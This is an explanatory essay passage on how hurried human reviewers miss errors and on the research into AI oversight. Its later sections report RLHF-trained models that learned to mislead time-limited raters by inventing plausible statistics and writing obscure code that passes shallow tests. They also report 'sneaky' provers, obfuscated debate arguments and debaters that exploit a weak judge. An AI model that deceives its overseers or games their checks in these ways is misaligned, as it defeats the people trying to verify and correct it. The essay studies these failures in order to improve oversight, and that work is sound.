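Both the Spinozan and Cartesian views therefore imply that a hurried reviewer will accept too many unconfirmed findings from a team she trusts. If she distrusts the team, the Spinozan view still implies that haste makes her accept more findings, but on the Cartesian view it could make her doubt findings the team had confirmed. On the Cartesian view, then, haste could shift her acceptance bias, in the signal detection sense, in either direction. She could also notice that she had forgotten whether a finding was confirmed, so a form with a "not sure" option could prompt her to check the report again.

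Experiments by Hasson and colleagues suggest that the engineer's wording may matter too. The word "unconfirmed" beside a finding gives the reviewer nothing else to remember. She might remember the doubt better if the engineer wrote that the logs for that hour were missing and that a disk fault would have looked the same. This is an extrapolation, though, because the experiments used statements marked false rather than unconfirmed.

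## Checking when there is more to check than time allows

The reviewer with ten minutes for the engineer's report could check the unconfirmed findings herself, but every check uses up time she needs for the rest. She has to decide which claims deserve one. Let p be the chance, as she sees it, that a claim is false, L the loss if she accepts a false claim, and c the checking cost, meaning the time and effort it takes to verify the claim. (This c is unrelated to the acceptance bias c of signal detection theory.) If she accepts the claim unchecked, she loses p × L on average. If she checks it, and the check always exposes a false claim, she pays only c. So she should check when

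p × L > c

Suppose that accepting a false claim would create 90 minutes of repairs for her team and that a check takes 6 minutes. Checking is then worthwhile if she thinks the claim has more than a 6.7 per cent chance of being false. At 10 per cent, skipping the check would lead to 9 minutes of repairs on average, so she checks. Now suppose the author pads his explanation, polishes the prose and mentions that a senior engineer agrees, and her estimate falls to 5 per cent. The expected repair time is now 4.5 minutes, so she skips the check, although the claim is as likely to be false as before.

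Her decision is sensible given what she believes, but such features can change beliefs without adding evidence, as the longer AI explanations and the Nobel laureate's name did in the earlier experiments. The appearance of a careful process may do the same. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), people who inspected the long logs of AI agents missed small but important errors and could rely on the agents too much when the process looked reasonable. Length also raises c, because a longer explanation takes longer to check, so padding discourages checking in two ways. Under the sufficiency principle, a reviewer who already feels sure enough also stops checking.

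### Sixty claims in two hours

Suppose she has 120 minutes to review 60 claims, 6 of them false, and that a check still takes 6 minutes. Checking all 60 would take six hours, so she has time for only 20. If she picks them at random, she will catch 2 false claims on average and accept the other 4. She will catch none about one time in 13.

She does better if she uses a valid cue to choose which claims to check. Suppose 20 of the claims come without a test result, and 5 of the 6 false claims are among them. If she checks those 20, she catches 5 false claims and accepts 1.

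Now suppose she chooses by the length of the explanations instead. Forty of the claims have long explanations, so she trusts those and checks the 20 with short ones. If false claims have long explanations as often as true ones do, she trusts 4 of the 6 false claims and catches 2, the same number she would expect to catch by checking 20 claims at random. If authors pad most heavily where their evidence is thin, so that 5 of the 6 false claims have long explanations, she catches 1.

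| How she chooses the 20 claims | False claims caught | False claims accepted | False share of the 40 unchecked claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 2 | 4 | 10% |
| Those without a test result | 5 | 1 | 2.5% |
| Short ones, when false claims are long as often as true ones | 2 | 4 | 10% |
| Short ones, when 5 of the 6 false claims are long | 1 | 5 | 12.5% |

In the last case, she would also reasonably conclude that the other 40 claims contain hardly any false ones, since she found only one among the 20 she suspected most. They actually contain 5.

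She could instead spend three minutes on each of 40 claims. If a three-minute check exposes a false claim half the time, she again catches 2 false claims on average, so the shorter checks help only if they do better than that.

Even an unhurried check can miss a fault. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people supervised an AI agent that wrote code. They ran tests and looked over the results but never made the check that would have revealed a hidden fault, and they sometimes misread what they saw. Their confidence was about the same on every task, although their success at finding defects varied widely. If q is the chance that a check exposes a false claim, the rule becomes p × q × L > c. A reviewer who overestimates q will spend time on checks that reveal little and then trust the claims that pass.

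### Suspicion, stakes and time

In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026), people made decisions with the help of a language model that was sometimes wrong, and some of them could see how uncertain the model was. People shown the uncertainty of the whole answer reported searching the internet in 51 per cent of cases where the model was wrong and 40 per cent where it was right. Those shown no uncertainty, or uncertainty for single words, checked right and wrong answers about equally often.

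The display was therefore a valid but weak cue. If the reviewer with 60 claims split her 20 checks between true and false claims in the same proportions, she would catch about 2.5 false claims instead of 2. The gain is small because people also searched for so many of the correct answers.

Raising L should lead people to check more. In *Raising the Stakes* (2025), people with more at stake took longer over their decisions, but they also tended to defer more often to the AI when it was wrong, though this was a medium-sized trend and not a firm result. Possibly, people who cannot verify a recommendation spend the extra time finding reasons to agree with it, as Chaiken and Maheswaran's careful readers did with ambiguous arguments from a trusted source.

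Time pressure seems to increase reliance on AI advice. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), an experiment in computational pathology, participants' average dependence on AI advice was 0.48 without time pressure and 0.54 with it (p = 0.017), a difference of a little under half a standard deviation. More experienced participants depended on the advice less. Those who felt more confident while using the AI depended on it more, which fits the idea that advice can raise confidence without any checking. Greater dependence is not necessarily a mistake, because someone in a hurry may do well to follow an AI that is right more often than they are.

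The order in which people encounter judgments also matters. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025) describes two earlier studies in which time pressure seemed to make people stick with whichever judgment came first. Hurried people were less likely to depart from an AI's recommendation if they saw it at the start, and less likely to change their minds if they had already decided for themselves. A reviewer who reads an AI's verdict before the code is in the same position as the people who saw the recommendation first.

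*Flow-by-Flow* (Naito, 2026) cites research on real decisions by patent examiners whose promotions reduced the hours they had for each application. Afterwards they searched less for earlier inventions and granted more patents, and those patents were less valid on average. We cannot tell from this whether the examiners became worse at telling good applications from bad or merely more lenient, since either change would lower average validity.

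### What goes into a check

So far each check has taken a fixed six minutes. *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs* (2026) lists what verifying a scientific paper can involve. The reader has to identify the central claims, find the evidence for each, recover assumptions that the authors may not have stated, confirm that the evidence supports the claims, judge the methods and keep track of the limitations. Every reader who wants to verify a paper has to do this work again, whereas its authors organise the argument only once.

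Naito divides a reviewer's work on each item into three parts. The first, which he calls triage, is working out what kind of statement she is reading, such as a fact, an inference or an opinion, because each calls for a different standard. She then judges the statement and acts on her judgment, for instance by writing a reasoned rejection. He argues that more accurate AI mainly reduces the work of judging, partly because reviewers who rarely find errors stop looking for them. If triage takes one of the six minutes, judgment three and the response two, halving the time for judgment would save only a quarter of the total. The analysis is theoretical, and Naito has not measured the three parts.

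Fang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Inline Citation Verification in Scholarly Communication*, interviewed 12 referees and surveyed 203 about how they check whether a paper's citations support its claims. The most common difficulty was lack of time (87.7 per cent), followed by finding the relevant passage in the cited source (63.1 per cent), mental effort (47.3 per cent), unfamiliarity with the field (43.3 per cent) and getting access to the source (40.4 per cent). Fewer than one in ten of those who read reviewer guidelines had seen detailed instructions for checking citations.

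These answers are easy to believe given the workload. Fang and colleagues report that the average paper at CHI, a leading conference on human-computer interaction, contained about 15 citations in the 1980s and more than 80 in 2024. Checking 80 citations at six minutes each would take a referee eight hours.

The interviews suggest that referees choose what to check much as the rule recommends. They check citations behind claims they consider important, such as the gap that a paper sets out to fill, where L is high. They tend to skip background citations if the surrounding text seems plausible, which lowers p. One referee said that if the related work looked reasonable, "I won't spend time checking whether it is reliable". Referees will therefore often miss bad citations in a plausible paragraph. Fang and colleagues describe one case, a short letter of 1980 that reported that addiction was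 rare among hospital patients who received narcotics. Other publications have cited the letter more than 1,700 times, often as evidence that opioids are not addictive, and by 2017 fewer than 20 per cent of the citations had acknowledged that it covered only hospital patients.

One survey result goes against the rule. Referees who trusted citations more reported checking more of them, although a lower p should make checking less worthwhile. Perhaps people who take citations seriously both trust and check them, or referees who check citations come to trust them because most hold up. The survey cannot distinguish these explanations. It also relies on what referees say they do, and only 3 to 4 per cent of the researchers contacted completed it.

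Readers behave differently when checking is their task and the tools are at hand. Nguyen-Truong, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Fact-Check Your Information (FYI)*, gave 22 people a browser extension that placed an article's dataset beside the text, along with an automatic checker, a chatbot, a table and a chart builder. Some participants started with the AI's verdict and confirmed it by hand, some started by hand and supplemented their work with the AI, and others did both in parallel. They audited the AI mainly by drawing charts. Their trust in it grew when several tools agreed and fell when its answers were inconsistent. But agreement is good evidence only if the tools make different mistakes, and the checker and the chatbot both relied on AI. The study also shows little about what people do unprompted, since most news readers have no dataset beside the article and nobody asking them to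 use one.

### Rare errors and several tasks at once

When errors are rare, people miss a larger share of them. *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* describes an experiment by Wolfe and colleagues in which people searching for a target missed 7 per cent of targets when one was present in 50 per cent of trials, 16 per cent when one was present in 10 per cent, and 30 per cent when one was present in 1 per cent. The effect also occurs outside the laboratory. *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* reports that clinicians reading mammograms missed cancers when 1 per cent of cases had cancer, but found the same cancers when half the cases did. According to *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, airport security staff and drivers looking out for hazards are also susceptible.

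People miss more targets when targets are rare, partly because they become less willing to report one. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* explains that this lowers both correct detections and false alarms. People also conclude sooner that nothing is there and look at fewer objects, which resembles skipping checks. Haste does not fully explain the misses, since making people answer more slowly did not help in experiments reviewed in *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*. However, *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading* found no rise in misses for rare targets, even among novices, perhaps because the task was fairly easy.

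The rule partly justifies looking less hard for something rare, because p is low. If Wolfe's figures applied to 1,000 claims, a reviewer would miss 16 false claims if 100 were false and 3 if 10 were. So if an AI system made a tenth as many errors, she would accept about a fifth as many, not a tenth. If the system also produced ten times as many claims, she would accept about 30 false ones, more than the original 16. When L is very large, as with a missed cancer, looking less hard is harmful even if it saves time on most cases.

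Adding reviewers does not necessarily help. Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026), in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, analysed data from students who classified images of white blood cells as cancerous or not. When 10 per cent of the cells were cancerous, the students missed 51.1 per cent of them on average, and the majority verdict of seven students missed more. If each of three people independently catches a cancerous cell with probability r, the majority catches it with probability

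r³ + 3r²(1 − r)

A majority vote of three reviewers is less likely to catch an error than a single reviewer whenever r, the single reviewer's chance of catching it, is below one half. With r = 0.489, the majority's chance is 0.483. If a single objection were enough to stop an item, as in many code reviews, three independent reviewers would catch 87 per cent of errors. But reviewers who all expect errors to be rare are likely to miss the same ones, and the benefit would then be smaller.

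Dividing attention also makes people worse at monitoring automation. In Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), people whose only task was to monitor an automated system detected its failures very efficiently, regardless of how its reliability varied. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of this research, concludes that people, including experts, become complacent about automation when other tasks compete for their attention, and that simple practice does not cure this. In one study cited in *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential*, people caught more failures when the automation was less reliable, but still fewer than when they did the work by hand.

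Competing tasks don't fully explain missed errors, because Wolfe's participants had only one task and still missed rare targets. A code reviewer who approves an agent's changes between meetings both seldom sees a fault and is distracted when one appears.

### More changes than reviewers can read

Naito states an institution's limit as an inequality: its reviewers can examine everything properly only if the number of items multiplied by the time each one needs is no more than the time they have. In the example, a reviewer has 120 minutes to check 60 claims that need 6 minutes each, so she can cover a third of them. If the number of claims doubles to 120, 12 of them false, and her time stays the same, 20 random checks will still catch 2 false claims on average. She will now accept an average of 10 false claims instead of 4, but anyone who counts only the errors she catches will miss the increase.

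Software companies are now in something like this position. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines a mid-sized company whose chief technology officer announced in June 2025 that engineers should use AI to double their output of merged code changes (those added to the shared code) within a year. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 changes between January 2024 and April 2026. The average active developer went from 21.2 changes a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. Total volume grew by a factor of 3.1 while the number of reviewers grew by a factor of 1.5, so the average load per reviewer about doubled.

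| Share of changes | Earlier | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| At least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| Human review with a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| Human approval without comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| Automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

The median reviewer kept commenting on about three changes a month while her silent approvals roughly doubled, so almost all of the extra load was approved without comment. The records don't measure how carefully reviewers read, so some of them may have read the code closely and found nothing to say.

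He and colleagues compared changes by the same author in the same month, allowing for size. AI-written changes drew about 9 per cent more human comments and took about 20 per cent longer from first human review to merging, and the study did not find that reviewers approved them with less scrutiny than others. At this company the decline in scrutiny seems to come from the total volume of changes and to affect all of them.

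The evidence from open-source projects is more mixed. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined between 54,000 and 162,000 merged changes per quarter. People other than the author formally reviewed about 80 per cent of the changes with no trace of AI. The rate for changes with a trace of AI was typically about 8 percentage points lower. That gap disappeared after weighting by contributor, which suggests that it came from a small number of prolific people. The review rate for contributors the paper calls fleet operators fell below 30 per cent, but it had been only about 50 per cent before AI agents came into use.

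Reviewers in these projects also seem to consider how much harm a mistake would do. In *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026), projects that sometimes merged changes without review did so for 69 per cent of AI agents' changes to tests, 41 per cent of their reorganisations of existing code and 25 per cent of their bug fixes. For human changes, the rates ranged only from 8 to 14 per cent. Giving less attention to changes that seem less harmful looks like a sensible use of limited time, but skipping review of tests is risky, because a reviewer who later relies on a faulty test will take it as evidence that other code works.

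*On Autopilot?* (2026) found a pattern that is harder to defend. Most changes that people wrote with AI were closed without explicit review, and contributors with little ownership of the code got such changes approved faster, and with less scrutiny, than core members did. The reverse was true for changes written without AI. Reviewers have more reason to suspect an error from someone who barely knows the code, so p should be higher for these contributors. Polished AI-written code may hide the signs of inexperience that reviewers used to notice.

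### Flat merge and revert rates

While human review decreased, the share of the company's changes that were merged into the shared code fell from 91 to 85 per cent, which He et al. describe as essentially flat. Because there were 3.1 times as many changes, about five times as many were left unmerged. The share of changes that reverted, or undid, an earlier one declined slightly.

A merge rate depends on both the quality of the changes and the strictness of the reviewers, so it can stay the same when both fall. Suppose that 90 of every 100 changes are sound, and that reviewers merge 98 per cent of the sound ones and 30 per cent of the flawed ones. The merge rate is about 91 per cent, and 3 flawed changes are merged. Now suppose that only 80 are sound, and that hurried reviewers still merge 98 per cent of the sound ones but 65 per cent of the flawed ones. The merge rate is again about 91 per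 cent, but 13 flawed changes are merged.

The revert rate is more informative because it depends on what happens after merging. But developers can revert a flawed change only after somebody notices the fault. If colleagues used to revert one of those 3 flawed changes and now revert one of the 13, the revert rate stays the same. Colleagues who no longer read much of the code may well notice fewer faults, and some faults take longer to appear than the study lasted. Developers may also repair a fault with a new change instead of reverting the old one, particularly when an AI tool can write the repair in minutes.

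Bug fixes per developer grew 2.6 times with AI use, compared with 1.8 times for all changes, but He and colleagues cannot tell whether the extra fixes addressed old faults or new ones. Developers who made AI-written changes were 5.3 percentage points more likely to open a bug fix in the same repository within a week, but they were also 4.8 points more likely to open a new feature there. They seem to have been busier in general rather than with repairs in particular. This comparison misses any fault that a colleague fixed.

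He and colleagues conclude that quality did not drop suddenly, but they cannot rule out slower or hidden costs. The first conclusion is reasonable, because a collapse in quality would probably have shown up in reverts. The flat rates also fit a more optimistic explanation, that automated reviewers now catch what people used to catch. He and colleagues did not measure how many faults either kind of reviewer found, and they note that researchers have only begun to evaluate automated reviewers.

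## AI models trained on the approval of hurried reviewers

People who rate an AI model's answers have a wider influence than a code reviewer who approves one change without reading it, because developers use the ratings to train the model. If raters tend to accept a certain kind of answer, the model will learn to give more answers of that kind, whether or not they are correct.

The usual method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Developers first ask people whether an answer is good, or which of two answers is better. People are too slow to rate all the answers that training requires, so developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict the ratings. The language model then writes answers, the reward model scores them, and the training software adjusts the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely.

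The score is two steps removed from what the developers want. They want right answers, but raters can only approve answers that look right in the time available, and the reward model only predicts what raters would approve. Let a be the share of the model's answers that are right, and let H and F be the shares of right and wrong answers that a rater accepts, as before. Then

approval = aH + (1 − a)F

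Suppose the model is right half the time. The unloaded code reviewer in the earlier example accepted 90 per cent of true claims and 20 per cent of false ones, so she would approve 55 per cent of the answers. If the model improved until 60 per cent of its answers were right, she would approve 62 per cent. The busy reviewer who went by length accepted 90 per cent of true claims and 60 per cent of false ones, so the same improvement would raise her approval only from 75 to 78 per cent. If the model instead padded its wrong answers until she accepted 85 per cent of them, her approval would rise to 87.5 per cent with no improvement in accuracy. Each extra percentage point of accuracy raises approval by H − F points, so the worse raters are at telling true claims from false ones, the less training rewards right answers.

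### Three minutes for a long passage

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this with human raters in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. In one task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a passage and argued for its choice. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, or word pieces, which most people would need about 15 minutes to read. The 35 raters could consult the passage but had only three minutes to decide. In the other task, a model wrote a program to solve a problem. Ten students of computer science or electronic engineering had ten minutes to judge the program and could run it on tests they wrote themselves.

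Wen and colleagues knew which answers were right because people without a time limit had settled the reading questions and each programming problem came with about 34 tests. The researchers trained the question-answering model with two reward models, one imitating votes on Chatbot Arena and the other imitating ratings of arguments for the same kind of question. They had too few human ratings for programming, so they rewarded a program if it passed the two easiest tests. This approximated human checks reasonably well, since raters in a pilot study had written an average of 2.4 simple tests per program.

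The table compares raters' verdicts on 250 questions per task before and after training. The last column covers only questions that the model got wrong both times.

| Task and reward | Change in approval | Raters' error rate | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, Chatbot Arena votes | +9.4 points | 40.8% to 48.2% | 46.7% to 70.2% |
| Questions, ratings for the same task | +6.0 points | 42.9% to 58.5% | 41.0% to 65.1% |
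| Programs, two easiest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% to 45.7% | 29.6% to 47.9% |

Accuracy barely improved in any of the three. About half the answers in the first row were right, so an error rate of 48.2 per cent is close to guessing. After training, these raters were not only lenient but had almost lost the ability to tell right answers from wrong ones.

The raters kept trying after the model was trained. They earned $3 for a correct verdict on a reading question and $1.50 for a wrong one, and they used the full three minutes both before and after the training. Raters who judged programs spent slightly longer on the trained model's work (558 seconds, compared with 540 before training) and wrote slightly more tests for it. In terms of the two-route account, the raters had the motivation but not the ability.

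Training made the question-answering model better at arguing for its wrong answers. Before training, it sometimes started by defending one answer and ended by defending the other, or invented evidence that was irrelevant to the question. Afterwards, it defended one answer throughout and invented evidence that looked relevant. It made up statistics to support one wrong answer about open-access journals, and a rater cited them as a reason to agree.

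The trained programming model wrote faulty programs that passed all of the three to five tests a rater tried, whereas the untrained model's faulty programs usually failed the first test. The trained model also made fewer of the mistakes that raters looked for first, such as reading past the end of a list. Its programs had fewer helper functions and more tangled logic, so raters who could not follow the code had to rely on their tests. In one case, the trained model's program passed 26.8 per cent of the official tests and the untrained model's passed 58.3 per cent, but the rater caught only the untrained model's error.

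The tangled code was probably a by-product, because the reward depended only on the two tests, not on how readable the code was. But the raters still had to judge code that was harder to check.

As a control, Wen and colleagues retrained the models, rewarding only correct answers and programs that passed every test. Accuracy rose, while approval rose slightly or fell. Raters accepted far fewer additional wrong answers than after the original training. This suggests that the flawed reward caused the problem, rather than reinforcement learning itself. However, the retrained question-answering model's explanations were often unconvincing and left raters unsure.

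### Doubts about the training

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code and found that, during training on the question-answering task, the software cut each passage to at most its first 482 tokens. When they asked GPT-4o to compare the cut and full passages, it judged 86 to 88 per cent of the cut ones too short to settle the question. The reward model was not given the passage at all. In their rerun, the trained model chose the same answer letter for about 98 per cent of questions and then argued for it.

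Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with Chatbot Arena votes, this time giving both models the full passage. They also used a newer language model and had it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49 to 72 per cent. In the original experiment, it had fallen from about 52 to about 50. When they cut the passages again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed near chance but no longer fell as the reward rose.

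The critics accept that optimising for human approval can give a model an incentive to mislead people, but doubt that the experiment shows how often this happens in ordinary training. They say Wen and his co-authors defended leaving out information as realistic, since human raters cannot read everything either. However, the original paper presented the set-up as standard practice and did not mention that passages had been cut.

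The criticism limits the experiment's evidence to a model that cannot find the right answer and is trained on a reward that does not distinguish right answers from wrong ones. Under those conditions, the model learned to argue well, and people with three minutes per question believed it. When the model can find the right answer and the reward does distinguish it from wrong ones, accuracy may improve instead. Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human evaluation, though, so we do not know whether people would have judged the better-trained model's remaining wrong answers any more accurately.

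The programming result is less affected. The software cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may explain why the trained model wrote such dense code. Chandna and colleagues would be somewhat surprised if these faults explained most of the effect, but they did not repeat the experiment.

### Training for answers that people can check

A developer could also reward a model for answers that are easy to check. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) did this at OpenAI with school maths problems in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*. They call an output legible if a checker can follow it well enough to spot any error. When they trained a model only to get the right answer, its solutions became hard to judge for people with limited time.

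Their method alternates between training a small model, the verifier, and a larger one, the prover. The verifier learns to predict which solutions are correct. The prover is then told to be either "helpful" or "sneaky". A helpful prover earns reward for correct solutions that convince the verifier, and a sneaky one for incorrect solutions that do. In the next round, the verifier trains on solutions from both.

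The reward for the helpful role differs from ordinary approval in one respect. Let v be the verifier's confidence in a solution, from 0 to 1. A reward that meets the conditions would be

reward = 1 + v if the solution is correct, and 0 if it is not

A wrong solution that fully convinces the verifier earns 0, while a correct one that does not convince it at all earns 1. If the reward were approval alone, the wrong solution would earn more.

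Over the rounds of training, the helpful prover became more accurate, and people with limited time judged its solutions correctly more often. It was more accurate than the model Kirchner and colleagues had started from but less accurate than the one trained only for right answers, a shortfall they call a legibility tax.

The people who checked the solutions also became worse at judging the sneaky prover, whose errors grew subtler, even though training made the verifier harder to fool. The method requires problems with known answers, which is why the researchers used school maths. It could teach a model to explain itself clearly on such problems, but developers would have to hope that the habit carried over to questions whose answers nobody knows.

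A later theoretical paper, *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026), allows for human mistakes. It treats a conversation between a person and a model as a series of checks, with guarantees that depend on how often a check lets a false claim pass and how often the person carries it out wrongly. As a rough example, if these rates are 30 and 10 per cent, a false claim survives one check at most 40 per cent of the time and three independent checks at most about 6 per cent. But if a botched check can also reject a true claim, three checks could reject up to about 27 per cent of true claims. Repeating a check also helps much less if a tired reviewer makes the same mistake each time.

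### A flaw that neither side can find

Distracted people think of fewer objections, so another AI system could supply them. In 2018 Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed that two AI systems debate a question before a human judge. They expected that telling a convincing lie would be harder than refuting one. In a version for long arguments, one debater splits its argument into steps, the opponent picks the step it thinks is false, and the first debater splits that step again. If each split produces ten parts, three rounds reduce a 1,000-step argument to the one step the judge has to check.

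Debate works only if the opponent can find a false step in an argument. In 2020 Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano described the obfuscated arguments problem, in which a debater splits its argument into steps so that one is false but neither debater can tell which.

Suppose, for example, that a debater claims 8,051 is prime and splits the claim into three: that it has no divisor from 2 to 30, none from 31 to 60, and none from 61 to 89. The last claim is false, because 83 × 97 = 8,051. With a number this small, anyone can find the error. For a number with hundreds of digits, a computer can quickly show that it is not prime, but nobody knows a fast way to find its divisors. The opponent would then know that one of the claims was false without being able to say which.

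Here the judge could run the quick test herself. But if the opponent has no such test to show her, it can say only that there is a mistake somewhere, and a dishonest opponent could say the same about a sound argument. For the judge this is an extreme case of message complexity, because no amount of attention would lead her to the flaw.

In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2025) have the opponent estimate the probability that each step is true, instead of requiring it to find the false step. The first debater then has to pick an estimate it considers wrong, and the debate continues on that step. Suppose one of an argument's 100 steps is false, neither side knows which, and the opponent puts each step at 99 per cent. The first debater cannot show that any estimate is wrong, because it cannot tell the false step from the others either. But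 together the estimates imply about one error, which is enough to defeat an argument that needs every step.

The guarantee assumes that the debaters have comparable computing power and that the argument is stable, meaning that small errors in the estimates don't change the conclusion. A much stronger debater might find the false step and exploit its opponent's ignorance of it. If the argument isn't stable, a dishonest debater could lower the estimate for every step of a sound 100-step proof by 1 per cent, and correcting one estimate would hardly help. An honest debater therefore needs an argument that tolerates some errors, such as one whose conclusion holds if any 60 of 100 measurements are right. Many tightly linked proofs don't tolerate such errors.

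The judge also has to get the last small step right. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Voudouris and colleagues showing that a dishonest debater could win if judges make systematic errors.

### People as judges

Experiments with human judges usually compare debate with a single AI adviser that argues for the wrong answer half the time. A judge who always agreed with the adviser would therefore be right half the time. This is a harsh comparison, because AI systems are right more often than that on most everyday questions. But it shows how easily one persuasive adviser can mislead people. *Confirmation bias* (2025) describes a 2024 study in which judges agreed more often with stronger advisers and became less accurate as a result.

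In early tests of debate in 2022, Alicia Parrish and colleagues found that one or two rounds did not help people with limited time answer hard questions about a passage. In 2023 Julian Michael and colleagues let debaters see a text hidden from the judges, who were more accurate after a debate than with a single adviser. Many of the errors with a single adviser occurred because the adviser obscured the relevant evidence.

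In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) asked 68 people with either mainstream or sceptical views about COVID-19 to judge claims about the disease, such as whether cloth masks block fewer particles than surgical ones. The AI debaters cited reference sources, and the judges could question the debaters over three rounds. Each claim took about 11 minutes. Accuracy rose from 63.2 to 70.1 per cent with debate, but went from 61.4 to 60.0 per cent with a single adviser.

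Much of debate's benefit came from judges keeping answers that were already right. Judges who started with the right answer kept it only 49.3 per cent of the time when a single adviser argued for the wrong one. Judges with mainstream views switched from a right answer to a wrong one in 8.6 per cent of debates, compared with 22.9 per cent of sessions with one adviser. For sceptics, debate did only 4.7 points better than the single adviser, which could be chance.

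Carro and colleagues gave their judges less information. They recruited 507 non-experts for five versions of the experiment, on little-known scientific and technical topics such as mirror life (organisms built from mirror-image molecules). Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated in three turns of at most 100 words each, so a debate took two or three minutes to read. The judges' accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent with debate and went from 51.3 to 48.8 per cent with one adviser.

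The improvement with debate was statistically significant, but the judges started below chance. Of 92 people, 38 answered correctly at first and 53 after the debate, and 53 out of 92 is not reliably better than tossing a coin. The final gap of about 9 points between debate and the single adviser is not statistically reliable either, as its margin of error is about 15 points either way. The result is clearer when the participants who read a debate before discussing it in a group are included. Together the two groups were right 61.3 per cent of the time, and those who were at least 75 per cent confident were right 74.0 per cent of the time. Discussion afterwards did not improve accuracy, but when judges' votes were combined and weighted by confidence, 65.3 per cent of the group decisions were right.

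Debate has helped people who did not know a subject when the debaters could show them relevant evidence and they had several minutes to question it. The gain was less certain when people had two or three minutes to read, and early experiments with short debates and little time found no gain. Neither Rahman's nor Carro's team varied the judges' time or distracted them, so we cannot say how much cognitive load a judge can bear before debate stops helping. A debate also gives the judge two arguments to read instead of one. People who knew less still benefited. In Rahman's experiment, judges with low initial confidence reached 76.7 per cent accuracy after debate, compared with 56.4 per cent after one adviser.

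### Debate as a training signal

If debate helps judges, developers could train models on judges' verdicts on debates instead of on simple approval. They would often use AI judges, because human ones are slow and expensive. Carro and colleagues found mixed results with AI judges. After reading the debates, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9 to 90.4 per cent, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3 to 79.0 per cent, although the fall was not statistically significant. Many of the facts were probably in the models' training data, so the debates gave them little new information.

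Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, used debate to decide which of a model's answers to reward. According to Carro and colleagues, this helped only when the debaters were better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. Carro and colleagues also report that, in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026), debate made models less likely to exploit flaws in the reward than ordinary training on AI feedback did. Wells and colleagues (2026) found that training with a weaker AI judge improved accuracy on mathematical problems, but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge's weaknesses.

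## What restores scrutiny

Developers can train models to give answers that are easier to check, but jurors and code reviewers have to judge whatever claims reach them. Other remedies try to help people while they judge. Researchers often count such a remedy as a success if people accept fewer false claims, but people who become more suspicious of all claims also accept fewer false ones. A remedy restores scrutiny only if it improves people's ability to tell true claims from false ones (d') and doesn't just shift their overall tendency to accept claims (c).

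A remedy also has to supply what the reviewer lacks, which may be time, attention, knowledge or motivation. Wen and colleagues' raters, for example, were motivated but had too little time, so higher pay would hardly have helped them.

### Finding the evidence faster

Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) compared three kinds of help for people who check AI answers. They had a language model extract five details from each of three articles about threatened animals, such as where a study took place and what it found. They replaced some answers with plausible wrong ones, so that on average 30 per cent were wrong, and asked 162 people to mark each answer as correct or incorrect. One group could open the full article, another saw only the three paragraphs that best matched the answer by keyword, and the third saw only a language model's explanation of the answer.

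The last three columns of the table follow from the group averages, assuming that exactly 30 per cent of the answers were wrong.

| Help | Seconds per answer | Judged correctly | Confidence (1 to 5) | Answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 45.8 | 85.7% | 4.1 | 71.5% | 26% | 1.97 | −0.35 |
| Three passages | 33.0 | 83.1% | 4.2 | 64.7% | 19% | 1.87 | −0.07 |
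| AI explanation | 25.4 | 80.8% | 4.2 | 86.5% | 60% | 1.83 | −1.15 |

The explanation made people faster and much more willing to accept answers, but it had little effect on how well they told right answers from wrong ones (d'). The d' for the explanation is the least certain of the three, because people accepted about 98 per cent of the right answers, and near 100 per cent a small change in the acceptance rate moves d' a lot. Overall accuracy did not differ significantly, but most of the answers were right, so accepting them was usually correct. If half the answers had been wrong and people had behaved the same way, they would have judged about 82 per cent correctly with the article or the passages and only 69 per cent with the explanation.

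At these rates, a reviewer short of time would catch about 17 errors an hour with the full article, 26 with the passages and 17 with the explanation. These figures are rough because the researchers timed only the answers that people judged correctly. But the passages made people slightly too strict, and the whole text may have worked better for answers that summarised several parts of an article.

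Irons and colleagues told participants that a different AI would check each answer and explain whether it was correct, but they had instructed the model to justify the answer. It sometimes pointed out an error anyway. The experiment therefore shows what happens when people believe an AI is checking answers that it was told to justify. An AI that really checked the answers might have made participants better at telling correct answers from incorrect ones.

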